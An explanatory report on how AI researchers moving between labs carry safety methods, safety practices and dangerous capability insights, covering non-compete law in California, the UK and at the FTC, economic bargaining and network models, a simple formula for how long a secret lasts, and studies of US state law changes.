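# Whether safety-relevant know-how can stay inside one AI lab when engineers move freely

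## What an AI lab knows and what a departing engineer may take

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They compete for the same few thousand researchers, and researchers who change employers take know-how with them. Know-how is knowledge of how to make something work, whether it is written down or only in someone's head, and some of it concerns safety. Economists call it a knowledge spillover when one firm uses what another has learned without paying for it. How far safety know-how spills over affects how much a lab can achieve by being careful on its own and whether it can keep a dangerous discovery to itself.

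A researcher in San Francisco who knows how her lab trains, tests and restricts its models could resign on Friday and start at a rival on Monday. People in senior safety posts make such moves. In early 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, as head of preparedness, a job that covers severe risks from its models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Andrea Vallone had just moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* describes her as the founder of OpenAI's "Model Policy" team, who had led its research on how a model should answer users in emotional distress.

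Staff can move from one AI lab to another with almost no gap between jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired Barret Zoph and two colleagues from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, just as the start-up was announcing Zoph's exit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) quotes a post in which an OpenAI executive wrote that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks".

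### Method, practice and dangerous insight

A safety method is a technique for making a model behave as intended, or for testing whether it does. One example is training a model to criticise and rewrite its own answers against a list of written principles. Another lab with similar models can test whether the technique works there.

A safety practice is an organisational routine with authority behind it. Suppose a lab releases no model until a separate team has measured its hacking ability, and the head of that team can stop the launch. The measurement is a method, while the practice is the rule about what the company must do with the result, together with someone's power to enforce it. When OpenAI disclosed in early 2026 that a new coding model had received a "high" risk rating in cybersecurity evaluations, outsiders learned the result of a test, but how much the rating constrained the company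 depended on what its rules required and who could enforce them. Our researcher can explain her old lab's rule to her new employer on her first morning, but she cannot bring the authority to enforce it.

A dangerous capability insight is knowledge of how to produce or draw out a hazardous ability in a model, or merely that this can be done. A departing engineer might know that a modest amount of extra training on one sort of data turned a model from a poor hacker into a good one. Even if she has forgotten the details, knowing that it worked is useful to a rival, because its staff then know there is a method to find.

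Most people who worry about AI risk want safety methods to spread and dangerous insights to stay secret. A safety method used by one lab protects only the people affected by that lab's models, while knowledge of how to build a hazardous ability becomes more dangerous with every organisation that has it. But labs have a commercial reason to keep some safety methods secret, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also helps sell the model.

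A harder problem is that one person usually holds all of this knowledge at once. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, a tester has to get the best performance out of it, and a tester who does that badly will report that the model is safer than it is. A good evaluator of dangerous capabilities therefore more or less has to know how to draw them out, and a lab that hires her to evaluate models also gains that skill.

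### Files, papers and tacit knowledge

Know-how also takes different forms, which greatly affect what an employer can do to protect it. Some of it is in files, such as source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), internal reports and records of experiments. Files are easy to copy, but a company can restrict access to them and search its logs for downloads.

Published papers are at the other extreme, since anyone can read them and a rival need not hire the author to get what is in the text. But a lab chooses how much to publish, and that choice can affect who stays. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind's recent difficulty keeping staff coincided with tighter publication rules. Researchers at Zeki, the firm behind the data, suggested that the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for research-minded people. The timing suggests this but doesn't prove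 it. If Zeki is right, withholding papers can lead researchers to leave, taking with them what the papers would have contained and more.

The rest is tacit knowledge, the part of know-how that its holders have not written down and often cannot. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in the 1960s that we can know more than we can tell. People can recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to list the features they went by. In an AI lab, tacit knowledge might include a sense of which settings in a training run matter, what the measurements look like a few hours before the run fails, and when a test score is too good to be true. It also includes memories of plausible ideas that failed, which can save a new employer months of trying the same ideas.

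Some of a lab's tacit knowledge is unwritten only because nobody had time to write it up. Some can't be written down, and newcomers learn it by working next to someone who has it, trying things and being corrected. That makes tacit knowledge slow to spread and hard to steal, so hiring someone who has it is often the most practical way to get it.

Safety methods can usually be published, but making them work on a particular model also takes tacit knowledge. Practices consist largely of habit and authority, and a written policy captures only part of them. Dangerous insights vary most. Some are skills built up over months, while others fit in one sentence that a departing engineer can pass on in conversation.

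### What the law offers an employer

An employer who wants to keep know-how in the building has five main legal instruments, though not all of them are available everywhere.

- A non-compete agreement limits a person's ability to work for a competing business, or to start one, after leaving a job. That is roughly the wording of the Department for Business and Trade's *Reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025), a British government paper.
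- A confidentiality agreement lets the leaver work anywhere but forbids her to disclose or use the old employer's confidential information.
- Trade secret law protects information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. It applies even where the contract is silent.
- A paid notice period keeps her on the payroll for some time after she resigns. If the employer tells her to stay at home meanwhile, the British call it garden leave.
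- Inevitable disclosure is a doctrine under which a judge can block a move, with no non-compete in the contract, because the new job would unavoidably draw on the old employer's secrets. A federal appeals court accepted the argument in 1995, in a dispute over a PepsiCo manager who was leaving for Quaker Oats. California's courts reject it.

Non-competes, garden leave and inevitable disclosure keep an engineer, and everything she knows, from moving to a competitor. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law let her move and restrict only what she does with information, so her former employer has to notice a leak and then prove it. This is hard to do with tacit knowledge. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a 2025 ruling by the federal appeals court covering California that a plaintiff must identify its secret precisely enough to separate it from what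 skilled people in the trade already know. A feel for when a training run is going wrong would be hard to describe that precisely. The guide adds that merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation, a principle a judge applied in February 2026 in a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against OpenAI.

None of these instruments distinguishes safety know-how from dangerous know-how. Trade secret status depends on commercial value and secrecy, so a lab could sue over a leaked safety method just as it could over a leaked method for creating a hazardous capability. A dangerous fact with no commercial value might not qualify as a trade secret.

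Some contracts also restrict what departing employees may say in public. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described an OpenAI exit agreement that forbade former staff to criticise the company for life and put their vested equity at stake if they refused to sign. Willison (2024) reproduces her account. OpenAI later withdrew the terms. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration among DeepMind's London employees in a similar dispute. Google said it does not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The employees wanted the old contracts changed as well. Such a clause does little to stop know-how from moving to a rival. Our researcher could still rebuild her old lab's release test at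 the new lab, but she could be in breach if she told a newspaper that the old lab had skipped the test.

### California's ban

Most US states enforce a non-compete agreement if its length and geographical reach are reasonable, as Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains, but California does not. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids a contract to the extent that it restrains anyone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". The current text, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* reproduces, requires courts to read the ban broadly, in line with a 2008 decision of the state's supreme court. It voids non-competes in employment "no matter how narrowly tailored", so even a six-month clause covering a single rival is void.

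That instruction came in with two laws that took effect on 1 January 2024. Gunderson Dettmer's *Navigating California's New Non-Compete Laws* (2023), a law firm's guide for employers, describes both. Assembly Bill 1076 wrote the court's reading into the statute and required companies to tell current and former employees in California, by 14 February 2024, that any non-compete they had signed was void. Companies that failed to do so risked civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Senate Bill 699 voids non-competes wherever and whenever the parties signed them, makes it a civil violation to enter into one or try to enforce it, and lets workers sue for damages and legal fees. On its face, it lets a Californian lab hire someone from Texas or London whose contract was valid at home. Gunderson Dettmer expected constitutional challenges to that reach, and a foreign court may still treat the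 contract as valid.

Under the main exception, a founder who sells a company can validly promise the buyer not to compete. Confidentiality terms can also be valid. Trellis' *Non-Solicitation Clauses in California* includes a ruling in which the court found no conflict between a covenant and section 16600 to the extent that the covenant protected the firm's confidential information.

Employers can still give engineers reasons to stay, but the state has restricted this too. Since January 2026, section 16608 has prohibited new contracts from including most "stay-or-pay" terms, which make a worker owe money for leaving. Chambers considers it reasonable to expect more trade secret suits as a result, since employers have fewer other means of protection, but does not estimate how large the increase will be. Employers can still pay people well to stay, with mixed results. Google spent more than $2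 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the Transformer design behind today's language models, and part of his start-up's team. In June 2026 Shazeer announced a move to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

A researcher in San Francisco may leave one AI lab and start at another right away. She may not take her old lab's files or use its trade secrets in the new job. She keeps what she understands about training and testing models, and the old lab has a legal remedy only if it can show that this knowledge includes an identifiable trade secret.

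### The federal rule that never took effect

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, issued a rule to ban nearly all non-competes across the country, as California already did. The agency estimated that the rule would affect 30 million workers. A district court in Texas set it aside nationwide before it could take effect.

The FTC appealed, but under new leadership it announced on 5 September 2025 that it had voted 3-1 to drop its appeals and accept the Texas ruling. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) objects that the rule would have voided thirty million existing contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states. Ferguson had voted against the rule in 2024, arguing that the agency had no power to issue it, and the Texas court had agreed. The appeals court closed the main case three days after the announcement, according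 to *Trump FTC Abandons Non-Compete Clause Rule, Prioritizes Enforcement Actions* by Gibson Dunn, whose lawyers had led the challenge. The agency now intends to take action against individual non-competes that it considers anticompetitive.

State law still governs non-competes at the end of 2026 because the federal rule failed. That failure changed almost nothing for labs in California, whose staff were already free to leave. It matters more for AI researchers in states that enforce non-competes.

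### DeepMind and the United Kingdom

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British courts treat a non-compete as an unenforceable restraint of trade unless the employer can show that the clause protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, duration and area. Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* notes that no statute governs non-competes, and that the government worries about employees obeying clauses that a court would not uphold.

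In April 2025, TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* summarised reports that DeepMind was using noncompete clauses to keep some staff, especially those working on its Gemini models, from joining rivals for months after they quit. Some senior researchers faced a year of paid garden leave, which one former employee described by saying, "That's forever in AI." Some researchers were reportedly considering a move to California to escape the clauses. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that someone from the lab contacted him every week "in despair", asking how to get out. He was recruiting for a competitor, so he had an interest in the matter. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes selectively. It is unclear from these accounts how many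 people the clauses held back.

A year-long non-compete delays an engineer's move to a rival rather than preventing it, so it protects the employer only if what the engineer knows goes out of date within the year. By Zeki's count, 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the twelve months before Fortune's August 2026 report went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Most leavers still went to direct rivals, but these figures don't show how many sat out a waiting period first, because DeepMind also employs people in California, where non-competes can't be enforced.

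The British position may soon change. A government consultation that opened in November 2025 offered several options, including an outright ban on non-competes like California's and a ban only for people earning below a threshold, with £125,140 as one suggested figure, according to Global Workplace Insider (2025). The competition regulator, the CMA (2026), favoured a ban below a threshold and a legal limit on the length of non-competes above it. The choice matters for AI because senior researchers at a leading lab presumably earn more than the suggested threshold and could still be bound by a non-compete if the ban applied only below it.

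In September 2026 Inherent Labs, a company founded by DeepMind alumni, published an open letter signed by 20 founders, calling for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation to stop non-competes being a "drag on innovation". Crane (2026), in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, observed that the government clearly meant to do something but had not said what. The Budget confirmed the plan but did not settle its content, and ministers expect to publish details early in 2027, according to Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Consultancies vulnerable as government plots non-compete axe*. The existing law applies until Parliament changes it.

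Even a ban on non-competes might change less than the founders hope. The law firm Freshfields noted that the proposals did not change confidentiality terms, and that employers might turn to longer notice periods and more garden leave. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, reported that City lawyers already had alternatives ready. A year's notice on full pay keeps a researcher away from a rival as effectively as a year's non-compete, and a company of Google's size can afford the salary. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has said that the government will look at long notice periods too.

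## Economic models of when knowledge leaves with staff

A Californian lab cannot forbid a researcher to join a rival, but it can pay her to stay. In *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel*, Pakes and Nitzan (1983) analyzed when this is profitable for a firm whose scientist learns something valuable on a project and could use it in a competing business. In their model, she leaves only if the two firms would earn more in total if both had the knowledge than her employer would earn if it alone had it.

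### Bidding for one researcher

Suppose an engineer knows a training technique that is worth $100 million to her lab as long as no other lab has it. If a rival learns it too, her lab's earnings from it fall to $60 million and the rival earns $30 million. The rival will therefore pay at most $30 million for what she knows. Her lab would lose $40 million if she left, so it can outbid the rival, and she stays for a premium of a little over $30 million.

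Now suppose the rival could earn 50 from the technique, perhaps because it has more computing power or sells to different customers. Her lab still won't pay more than 40 to keep her, so she leaves when the rival offers 45. The two labs then earn 110 between them instead of 100. Direct competition usually makes this outcome less likely, because two firms selling the same thing drive down each other's prices. It is more likely when the rival has something to combine the knowledge with.

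A researcher who expects knowledge gained on the job to raise her later pay should accept lower pay while she acquires it, which gives her employer part of that premium in advance. Møen (2005), in *Is Mobility of Technical Personnel a Source of R&D Spillovers?*, found this pattern among technical staff in research-intensive firms, who earned less early in their careers and more later. Firms and their staff therefore seem to put a price on some of the knowledge that moves, but that price reflects only what the firms and the researcher stand to gain or lose.

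Suppose the technique that was worth 60 plus 50 when shared also does 40 of harm to outsiders once a second lab has it. The total after her move is 110 minus 40, or 70, compared with 100 if she had stayed. She moves anyway, because the people harmed have no part in the negotiation. Leaving outsiders out can also keep useful knowledge inside one lab. If sharing the technique worth 60 plus 30 would bring outsiders 40 of benefit, the total would rise from 100 to 130, but her lab would still outbid the rival and keep it.

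A lab that cared about outsiders could bid more than its own loss. In the harmful case, it would have to pay about 50 to avoid losing 40, a net cost of 10 to prevent 40 of harm. The public would benefit, but the lab's shareholders would bear the cost, and they may have to pay again when the next rival makes an offer.

### What the bids mean for safety know-how

Some safety methods do not help a lab sell its model. A lab loses little when a rival learns one of these methods, so it has no commercial reason to pay an engineer to stay because she knows it. If the method also helps sell the model, the lab will bid for the people who can make it work. The bargaining model therefore implies that labs will least resist the spread of safety methods with the least commercial value, but rivals also have the least reason to look for those methods.

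Knowing a safety practice hardly affects how much labs will offer an engineer. A rule that lets a separate team stop a launch, for example, may cost a rival money, so the rival won't pay extra for someone who knows how the rule works. Her old lab has no reason to hide it either, and might gain if competitors accepted similar delays. The new lab will adopt the practice if its management wants it, or if customers or regulators insist.

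Whether a dangerous capability insight leaves with an engineer depends largely on whether there is a market for it. Skill at breaking into software overlaps with skill at finding and fixing its flaws, which customers will pay for, so a hacking insight could easily be worth more to two labs together than to one alone. An insight into how a model might help someone make a pathogen may have no commercial value. In that case, no rival will bid for it, but the engineer's lab also has no commercial reason to pay to keep it in-house, apart from fear of scandal or lawsuits. If she leaves for some other reason, she takes the insight with her.

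An engineer may well leave for reasons unrelated to what she knows about safety, because labs bid for people rather than for separate facts. If working at the rival is worth 15 to her because she likes the team or trusts its leadership more, her lab has to pay 45 to match an offer of 30. The lab would lose only 40 if she left, so it lets her go. Noam Shazeer announced a move to OpenAI despite Google's two billion dollars, though an outsider can't tell whether he went for money or for something else.

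The sums above also depend on her being the only person who knows the technique. If two people know it, the lab has to pay each of them about 30 to stay, because the rival needs only one. The lab would then spend 60 to prevent a loss of 40, so it does better not to pay. Retention pay is therefore a poor way to protect knowledge that a whole team shares.

A firm can reduce the risk of leaks by sharing a secret with fewer employees. *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing* (Rønde, 2001) shows that this may be the firm's best choice where the law protects secrets weakly, even if it makes the firm less productive. The gain is largest when the loss of efficiency is small and competition is neither very tough nor very weak. This fits the bidding logic, because a leak does little damage when competition is very weak, and a rival would earn too little from the secret to bid much for it when competition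 is very tough.

### Why labs hire people instead of buying ideas

In principle, the rival could buy the technique instead of hiring our researcher. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why such a sale is hard to arrange. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. Legal rights help only partly, because it is hard to define one item of information and distinguish it from similar ones. Using information also reveals some of it. For instance, a lab that releases a model with a new ability shows competitors that the ability is possible. Arrow also named the movement of staff between firms as a way that information spreads.

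Hiring a researcher avoids some of this problem. The rival pays for her time, and she brings the idea along with the tacit knowledge needed to make it work. But the rival still has to decide what to offer before it learns what she knows. Arrow suggested that a buyer in this position may go by the average value of such information in the past. Suppose half the researchers with her job title know something worth 50 to the rival and the other half know nothing special, so the rival offers 25 to any of them. Her lab knows which researchers have the valuable knowledge and would lose 40 for each one who left, so it matches the offer for them and lets the others leave. The rival then hires only researchers who know nothing special, and if it foresees this, it will offer less than 25.

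This kind of uncertainty could keep a secret inside a firm that would lose it if everyone knew its value. The barrier would be weaker in AI than in an industry of strangers, because leading AI researchers have often worked together and can guess who knows what.

Arrow also held that once information exists, if passing it on costs nothing, it is efficient to let everyone use it for free. By that standard, it is an advantage that ideas are hard to own. This is a good argument for publishing safety methods, but it doesn't extend to dangerous insights because it includes only the benefits to users, not the effects of their use on other people.

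### Secrecy and openness

Through contact with competitors, a lab both loses knowledge and gains it. *Innovation and Strategic Network Formation* (Dasaratha, 2023) models this exchange. Each firm can invest in discovering one idea of its own, and each chooses how open to be, from 0 to 1. The chance that one firm learns from another is the product of their openness levels, so if both choose 0.5, each has a one-in-four chance of learning from the other. What a firm learns can include ideas that the other firm learned from a third.

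A new product combines several ideas, and a firm profits from it only if it discovered one of the ideas and no other firm knows them all. Suppose a product needs three ideas, discovered by firms A, B and C. If B learns the other two, it makes the product and earns all the profit. If A then learns C's idea through B, both A and B can make the product, and competition eliminates the profit. C, which knows only its own idea, earns nothing in either case.

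When there are many firms, their choices settle at a threshold where each firm learns, on average, all the ideas of about one other firm. Below this threshold, ideas circulate only in small clusters, while above it one large connected group forms whose members learn a sizeable share of all ideas. Firms in a sparse network want more contact because it lets them combine ideas that nobody else has combined. In a dense network, they keep hearing the same ideas, so more contact teaches them little and exposes a great deal of what they know.

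If the industry stops at the threshold, the share of possible products that anyone makes falls towards zero as the number of firms grows. Even slightly more openness across all firms would prevent this. In an earlier version of the paper, Dasaratha (2019) listed refusing to enforce non-competes among the policies that could push firms over the threshold. Research subsidies do little until firms have crossed it. Bringing in researchers with no reason to be secretive, such as academics, can also help, because they pass ideas from one firm to another. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson had already suggested that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake its rival around Boston. In *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) regard their evidence from changes in state law as support for Dasaratha's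 result.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI labs. The threshold result holds for very large numbers of firms, and only a handful of labs build the most capable models. It also depends on competition eliminating all profit. If firms still earn something after a rival has learned the same ideas, they choose to be more open, and the network ends up above the threshold. Several labs sell models with similar abilities at the same time, which looks closer to the case where firms keep some profit.

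The larger problem is that the model counts every new product as a benefit. It also gives each firm a single level of openness for all its ideas. A lab can publish a safety paper and withhold a dangerous result, but it has much less control over which ideas spread when its researchers mix with competitors' staff or the labs hire from each other.

### How long a secret might last

None of these models gives the life of a secret in months. A simple formula can, although what follows is an illustration with round numbers and not an estimate for any real lab. The chance that a secret is still inside after t years is

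exp(−(n·m·q + r)·t)

Here n is the number of people who know the secret, m is the yearly rate at which each of them leaves for a rival, q is the chance that the rival then uses the knowledge, and r is the yearly rate at which outsiders discover it independently. In the formula, the risk of a leak or an independent discovery is the same each month, however long the secret has lasted.

If m is 0.10 and q is 0.3, each person who knows the secret adds 0.03 expected leaks a year, so 50 people add 1.5 and five people add 0.15. In the last column of the table, r is 1, meaning that outsiders make the discovery once a year on average.

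| People who know | Chance it is still secret after one year (r = 0) | Median life (r = 0) | Median life (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 5.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 5 | 86% | 4.6 years | 7.2 months |
| No leaks at all | 100% | no limit | 8.3 months |

If nobody outside the lab will rediscover a secret, cutting the number of people who know it from 50 to five adds about four years to its median life. If outsiders rediscover such secrets at a rate of one a year, the same cut adds about four months, and stopping every remaining leak adds only one more, because outsiders would still find the secret. With these inputs, leaks are a bigger threat than rediscovery only when more than 33 people know the secret.

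The same cap applies to legal delays. A British non-compete might keep a departing employee away from rivals for a year, but if r is 1, there is a 63% chance that somebody else will find the technique during that year.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar formula to estimate how long large conspiracies could last. He used exposed cases, including the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme and the FBI's faulty forensic tests, to estimate the yearly chance that any one insider would reveal the secret. His figures ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million, on assumptions that deliberately favoured the conspirators. The 3% a year used here is more than a hundred times the highest of them. A large gap makes sense because someone who exposes a conspiracy may lose their career, while an engineer who changes labs usually gets a raise. Grimes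 left out discovery by outsiders, which r adds here.

The simple formula also requires the number of people who know the secret to stay constant, as Grimes (2016) acknowledged in *Correction*, a note to the same paper. When the number changes, one has to add up the risk over time, as Grimes (2021) did in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. If the number of people who know a lab's secret grows steadily from five to 50 over a year, the secret has a 44% chance of lasting that year with no rediscovery, about half the chance it would have if the number stayed at five.

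The value of q depends heavily on the kind of knowledge. A dangerous insight that fits in one sentence might have a q of 0.9, which would lower the probability that five people keep it for a year from 86% to 64%. For a safety practice, q could be close to zero, since the practice depends on authority that the new employer has to grant.

Leaks are desirable when the knowledge is a safety method. If 50 people know the method, there is a 78% chance that at least one rival is using it within a year. If there are five rivals and the leavers spread evenly among them, each rival has a 26% chance of getting the method within the year, and the chance that all five get it is about one in 850. Onward moves between the rivals would improve those odds, and publication would improve them far more. Still, job moves are much more likely to carry a dangerous insight to one careless lab than to carry a safety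 method to all of them.

### Teams and partial knowledge

The formula assumes that people leave independently of one another, but often they don't. Barret Zoph and two colleagues left Thinking Machines Lab for OpenAI together. If the 50 people in the example left only in teams of five, with each person as likely to leave as before, the lab would have fewer separate departures. Its chance of keeping the secret for a year would rise from 22% to about 43%, assuming that each member of a departing team still has a 0.3 chance of getting the knowledge into use.

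That holds for a secret one person can carry. Much of what a lab knows may be useless to a rival that doesn't have all of it, as in Dasaratha's model, where a firm missing one idea can't make the product. Rønde found that a firm does better to give employees different pieces of information than to give some employees more than others. Suppose three people each hold one of three necessary pieces. If each leaves independently at a rate of 0.10 a year, the chance that all three leave within a year is below one in a thousand, and they would still have to choose the same rival. If they are friends who will only leave together, at that same rate, the chance is nearly 10%.

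Splitting knowledge up also hurts the lab's own work. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018), a study of HP's research arm, describes how restricting communication lowers the risk of a leak but sacrifices some of the better decisions and innovation that open communication brings. The harm could be large in safety work, because a tester who knows only one part of how a model's hazardous abilities came about may fail to draw them out.

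## What happened when states changed their non-compete law

How long a lab can keep a secret depends partly on how often its staff leave for rivals, which the law can affect. US states have changed their non-compete rules dozens of times since the 1980s. Economists have used these changes to measure how making it easier for employers to keep staff affects job moves and invention.

Much of this research tests Gilson's 1999 suggestion that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston, because Massachusetts did enforce them. Other writers credited the valley's open business culture, but Gilson thought the culture had grown out of the law. According to *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008), he called the Californian statute a "historical accident" of hurried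 nineteenth-century law-making. If so, California did not ban non-competes to suit an industry that already thrived on job moves.

Comparing two regions can't show whether the rest of Gilson's argument is right. Silicon Valley and Route 128 also differed in their products, investors and climate, and two cases are too few to separate the causes. Marx and colleagues cite a comparison of the 20 largest metropolitan areas by Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, who found that computer workers changed jobs more often in California but wrote that they could not rule out local culture as the explanation.

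Comparing states at one moment can be misleading. Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, plotted patents against the strictness of state law and found that stricter states had more patents. That could be because inventive firms had settled in those states for other reasons. When the economists followed states over time, stricter law was associated with fewer patents.

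### How an event study works

An event study compares a state that changed its law with states that did not, over the years before and after the change. If patents rise from 100 to 104 in the state that changed its law and from 100 to 120 in the others, the estimated effect is a fall of about 13%, even though the state has more patents than before. Researchers also check whether the two groups were already diverging before the change, because if they were, the later gap is weak evidence of the law's effect.

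The method fails if the law and the patents changed for the same reason, as when a legislature tightens the rules to help a struggling local industry. Court rulings are less prone to this problem because they begin with a dispute between one employer and one employee. In 2002, a Virginia judge held that keeping one's job was not enough in return for signing a non-compete after being hired, and the ruling changed the law for the whole state. Johnson and colleagues found that 90% of the changes between 1991 and 2014 came from court rulings. Fewer than one non-compete lawsuit in 200 overturned precedent, so firms could hardly plan for such a ruling.

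To compare changes of different sizes, these economists use an index based on the legal scholar Norman Bishara's work. It scores a state's law on seven questions, such as who must prove that a clause is reasonable and whether a judge may rewrite an overly broad one. The weighted total, rescaled to between 0 and 1, measures enforceability, which is how readily the state's courts uphold non-competes.

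### Michigan's accident and Hawaii's ban

Michigan banned non-competes in 1905 and lifted the ban in 1985, apparently by mistake. An antitrust reform repealed the statute that contained the ban, and more than twenty pages of legislative analysis did not mention non-competes. Louis Rabaut, a lawyer practising there at the time, told Marx and colleagues that "we were not even thinking about noncompete language". Two years later the legislature required non-competes to be reasonable but did not restore the ban.

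The researchers traced 98,468 inventors who had patented before the reform in Michigan or in another state that did not enforce non-competes. They counted a job move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different firm. In the 2008 draft, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to move, relative to inventors in the other states. Moves in Michigan levelled off while they rose elsewhere. Inventors at Michigan's car firms moved more, and the result is much stronger when the researchers treat them separately.

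The reform reduced job moves most among specialists. For inventors one standard deviation more specialised than average, the rate of moving fell by a further 12.4%. Marx and colleagues explain this by comparing a programmer who writes ordinary software with a speech recognition scientist. The programmer can take a job in another industry without breaching her non-compete, but most firms that want the scientist compete with her current employer. An AI researcher who knows how to train the largest models is in the scientist's position, so an enforceable non-compete would probably restrict her more than it restricted the average inventor in Michigan.

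Rabaut also recalled that Michigan employers grew less fond of non-competes over time. The clauses protected their own staff from poaching but made it harder to hire from competitors.

Some inventors responded by leaving Michigan. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, counted moves to firms in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. The share of Michigan patents in their sample that showed such a move rose from 0.24% before the reform to 0.32% afterwards, while the share in the comparison states fell from 0.20% to 0.13%. The researchers repeated the test with Ohio in place of Michigan, with the wrong year for the reform, and with transfers within a firm, which non-competes don't forbid. None of these tests found a statistically significant effect. The original result held when they left out moves to California, so California's weather and the dot-com boom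 can't be the whole explanation.

However, only about one patent in 500 showed a move, so the main comparison rests on a few dozen people. Marx and colleagues also report that Michigan's loss of inventors was greatest among those whose patents were cited most. In their figures, most of this gap between Michigan and the comparison states came from the comparison states, where the rate of moves among highly cited inventors fell from 0.26% to 0.10%. In Michigan it rose only from 0.27% to 0.31%.

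One engineer described how such a move can happen without a lawsuit. He worked for an internet search firm in New York and had an offer from a competitor nearby. When his employer threatened legal action, the competitor moved the job to its California office. DeepMind researchers reportedly also considered California as a way out of their contracts.

Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues, in *Locked In?*, found that these workers' mobility rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. The higher pay fits the bidding model, in which an employee with more outside offers gets a larger share of what her knowledge is worth. But Hawaii's technology industry is small, so the ban presumably gave engineers there fewer new options than it would in a city with many competing employers.

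### Fewer patents after a tightening

Johnson and colleagues set out to cover all 73 changes in state non-compete law from 1991 to 2014. To follow each state for ten years, they used only each state's first change, and only if there were enough years before and after it. This left 15 states, which they compared with 11 whose law had never changed. The average change was 0.08 on the scale from 0 to 1.

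After a tightening of that size, the number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, fell by 16 to 18%. The decline began soon after the law changed and grew over the following decade. When the researchers estimated the effect for each state separately, it was negative in ten of the 15.

Patents can fall after a state tightens its non-compete law even if invention does not, because patents disclose what they protect and a firm that can keep its staff may decide that secrecy is safer. Johnson and colleagues tested this explanation in drugs and medical devices, where firms patent nearly everything they invent because competitors can take the products apart. Patents fell there too, although the estimate is less certain. The researchers also used Glaeser's (2018) data on which listed companies mentioned valuable trade secrets in their annual reports, and found almost no increase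 in such mentions after a tightening.

The second test could miss an increase in secrecy. About 87% of the firms in that sample already reported trade secrets, and they could keep many more inventions secret without changing their answers. Johnson and colleagues cite a study of California by Kang and Lee, which found that firms there traded off patents against secrecy when non-competes became harder to enforce. Some of the missing patents may therefore reflect inventions that firms kept secret, but secrecy alone doesn't easily explain the drop in medical patents.

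Johnson and colleagues' most direct test of whether staff carry knowledge between firms compares patents that cited at least one other US company with patents that cited none. If staff do carry knowledge, a stricter law should reduce the first group more, because those inventions build on other companies' work. They describe the effect on the first group as twice as large, but their estimates imply an even wider gap, with patents falling by about 12% in the first group and about 4% in the second after an average tightening of the law. The difference between the groups is only marginally significant over the first five years and not statistically significant over the full ten, so it could be due to chance.

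The researchers also compared 19 technologies and found that patents fell most in those where inventors' job moves fell most. They call this evidence suggestive, since something else could have reduced both.

### Ohio and the venture-backed firms

Reinmuth and Rockall found a similar figure for patents using a different record of legal changes. They studied 26 changes between 1991 and 2016, 17 of which tightened the law, and followed each state for five years.

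Until March 2004, an Ohio employer that wanted existing staff to sign non-competes had to give them something in return. The state's supreme court then ruled that letting them keep their jobs was enough, so firms could immediately introduce the clauses and give almost nothing in return. Reinmuth and Rockall compared Ohio with a weighted average of states whose law had not changed, and found that Ohio's patenting fell behind. They also tracked people who invented business software. Before the ruling, these inventors' moves between Ohio firms, into the state and out of it had followed similar trends. Afterwards, moves between Ohio firms dropped sharply below the other two. One would expect this if the ruling was responsible, because non-competes usually cover a limited area.

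Reinmuth and Rockall report in a 2026 summary of their results that within five years of a typical change making non-competes easier to enforce, corporate patents fell by about 14% and the share of inventors changing employer fell by 31%. Among firms that had ever received venture capital, patents fell by 23% and inventors' moves by 64%. Patents fell by 32% in young technical fields, which include much of modern software, compared with 13% in older ones. Firms also cited their own patents more and other firms' patents less, as one would expect if new recruits were bringing less knowledge with them.

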